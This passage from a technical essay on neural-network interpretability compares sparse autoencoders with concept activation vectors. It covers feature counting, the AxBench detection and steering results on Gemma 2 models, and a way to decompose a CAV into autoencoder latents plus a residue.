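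Splitting raises the count, but omitted features lower it. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may contain such features, and in the patient-neuron study this was always at least 24% of the variance. We can't tell from the count alone whether splitting or omission has the larger effect.

The directions an autoencoder finds may not be ones the network itself uses, either. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a study in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. Shi and colleagues cite another in which some autoencoders' directions barely moved from their random starting points, yet these autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A dictionary full of latents with sensible names is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses those directions.

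A list of separate directions also omits how features are grouped. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical three-dimensional layer in which "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions at right angles to that plane. The first three features each have a dimensionality of 2/3 and the other two each have 1/2, for a total of 3. An autoencoder would return the five directions but not their grouping. The paper distinguishes features that share dimensions to save space from features that share them because they are related, as the days of the week are. Separating the first kind makes a layer easier to read, but separating the second can discard something the network uses.

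I would trust a feature count much more if it stayed about the same across several dictionary sizes and random starting points, differed clearly from the count for random directions, and was reported with the size of the residue.

### Finding and steering named concepts

An analyst can build a CAV for a named concept or look for a matching latent. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for 500 concepts in each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 2 and two in the 9-billion-parameter version. The concepts came from the automatic labels of existing autoencoder latents. A language model wrote examples of each concept, and the methods that used labelled data had 144 training examples per concept, half of which did not contain the concept. The detection test also included misleading texts that used a related word in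 a different sense.

For steering, the model answered general instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 2, much as in the steering tests by Scherbakov and colleagues. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
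| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The CAV methods were clearly better at detection than latents chosen by label. Most of that gap disappeared when Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the latent with the highest AUROC, so the automatic labels were probably a bigger problem than the dictionary. Word counts did nearly as well as the best methods, so a method could pass much of the detection test using vocabulary alone.

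In steering, the mean difference scored more than twice as high as the classifier, although the two were equally good at detection. This fits the earlier finding that classifier weights are suited to recognising a concept and mean differences to adding it. Both scored far below prompting. Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors scored higher, at about 1.2, but their prompts already matched the concept's theme.

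Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this comparison underestimated autoencoders. They matched latents in the 9-billion-parameter model to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and chose the steering strength separately for each latent. In several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though worse than prompting.

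This shows that some latents steer well but were overlooked because of bad labels. It doesn't show that latents steer better than CAVs, because the researchers kept only concepts for which they had found a good latent and didn't build mean-difference CAVs for the same concepts. The new concepts may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too.

The choice of dataset can matter as much as the choice of method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which tests autoencoders on probing tasks, lists nine scores for each dataset. On one dataset, eight of the nine are 1.000, and on another they range from 0.551 to 0.856. A comparison using only easy concepts would find hardly any difference between the methods.

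If the analyst has labelled examples of the concept, the mean difference is the better starting point. It takes little compute and doesn't depend on whether an autoencoder learned a matching latent. Autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

### Taking a CAV apart

The two tools can also be combined, by using an autoencoder to see what a CAV mixes together. Every activation is the autoencoder's reconstruction plus a residue r. Averaging over the positive and negative sets and subtracting gives

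ā₊ − ā₋ = Σ (z̄ᵢ₊ − z̄ᵢ₋) uᵢ + (r̄₊ − r̄₋),

where z̄ᵢ₊ and z̄ᵢ₋ are the average values of latent i in the two sets. The left side is the mean-difference CAV before scaling. The right side divides it exactly into one part for each latent and a part that the autoencoder can't explain.

In the stripes-and-grass example, suppose the autoencoder has found both features correctly. The stripes latent averages 1 in the striped pictures and 0 in the others, a difference of 1. The grass latent averages 0.8 and 0.2, a difference of 0.6. The CAV is therefore 1 part stripes and 0.6 parts grass, and the analyst learns this without having suspected or labelled grass.

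Running the CAV itself through the autoencoder, instead of using the averages, can give wrong results because a CAV is a difference between activations, whereas the autoencoder learned from activations themselves. The constants in c suit typical activations, and the ReLU can't return a negative value. If grass were less common in the striped pictures than in the others, its true contribution would be negative, but the autoencoder could only output zero.

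The parts still need checking. If the dictionary has split grass into lawn and meadow, each may look too small to matter, so the analyst should add similar latents together before ranking them. Latents with overlapping directions can also have large contributions that partly cancel. A latent's label may be wrong, so the analyst should look at the inputs that activate it and steer with its part of the CAV on its own to see how the output changes.

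If a CAV built from balanced examples separates new examples well, but most of its length lies in the residue r̄₊ − r̄₋, the layer contains information about the concept that the autoencoder's dictionary lacks. Repeating this test for hundreds of named concepts would give a rough idea of how incomplete the dictionary is, and so how far to trust a feature count based on it.
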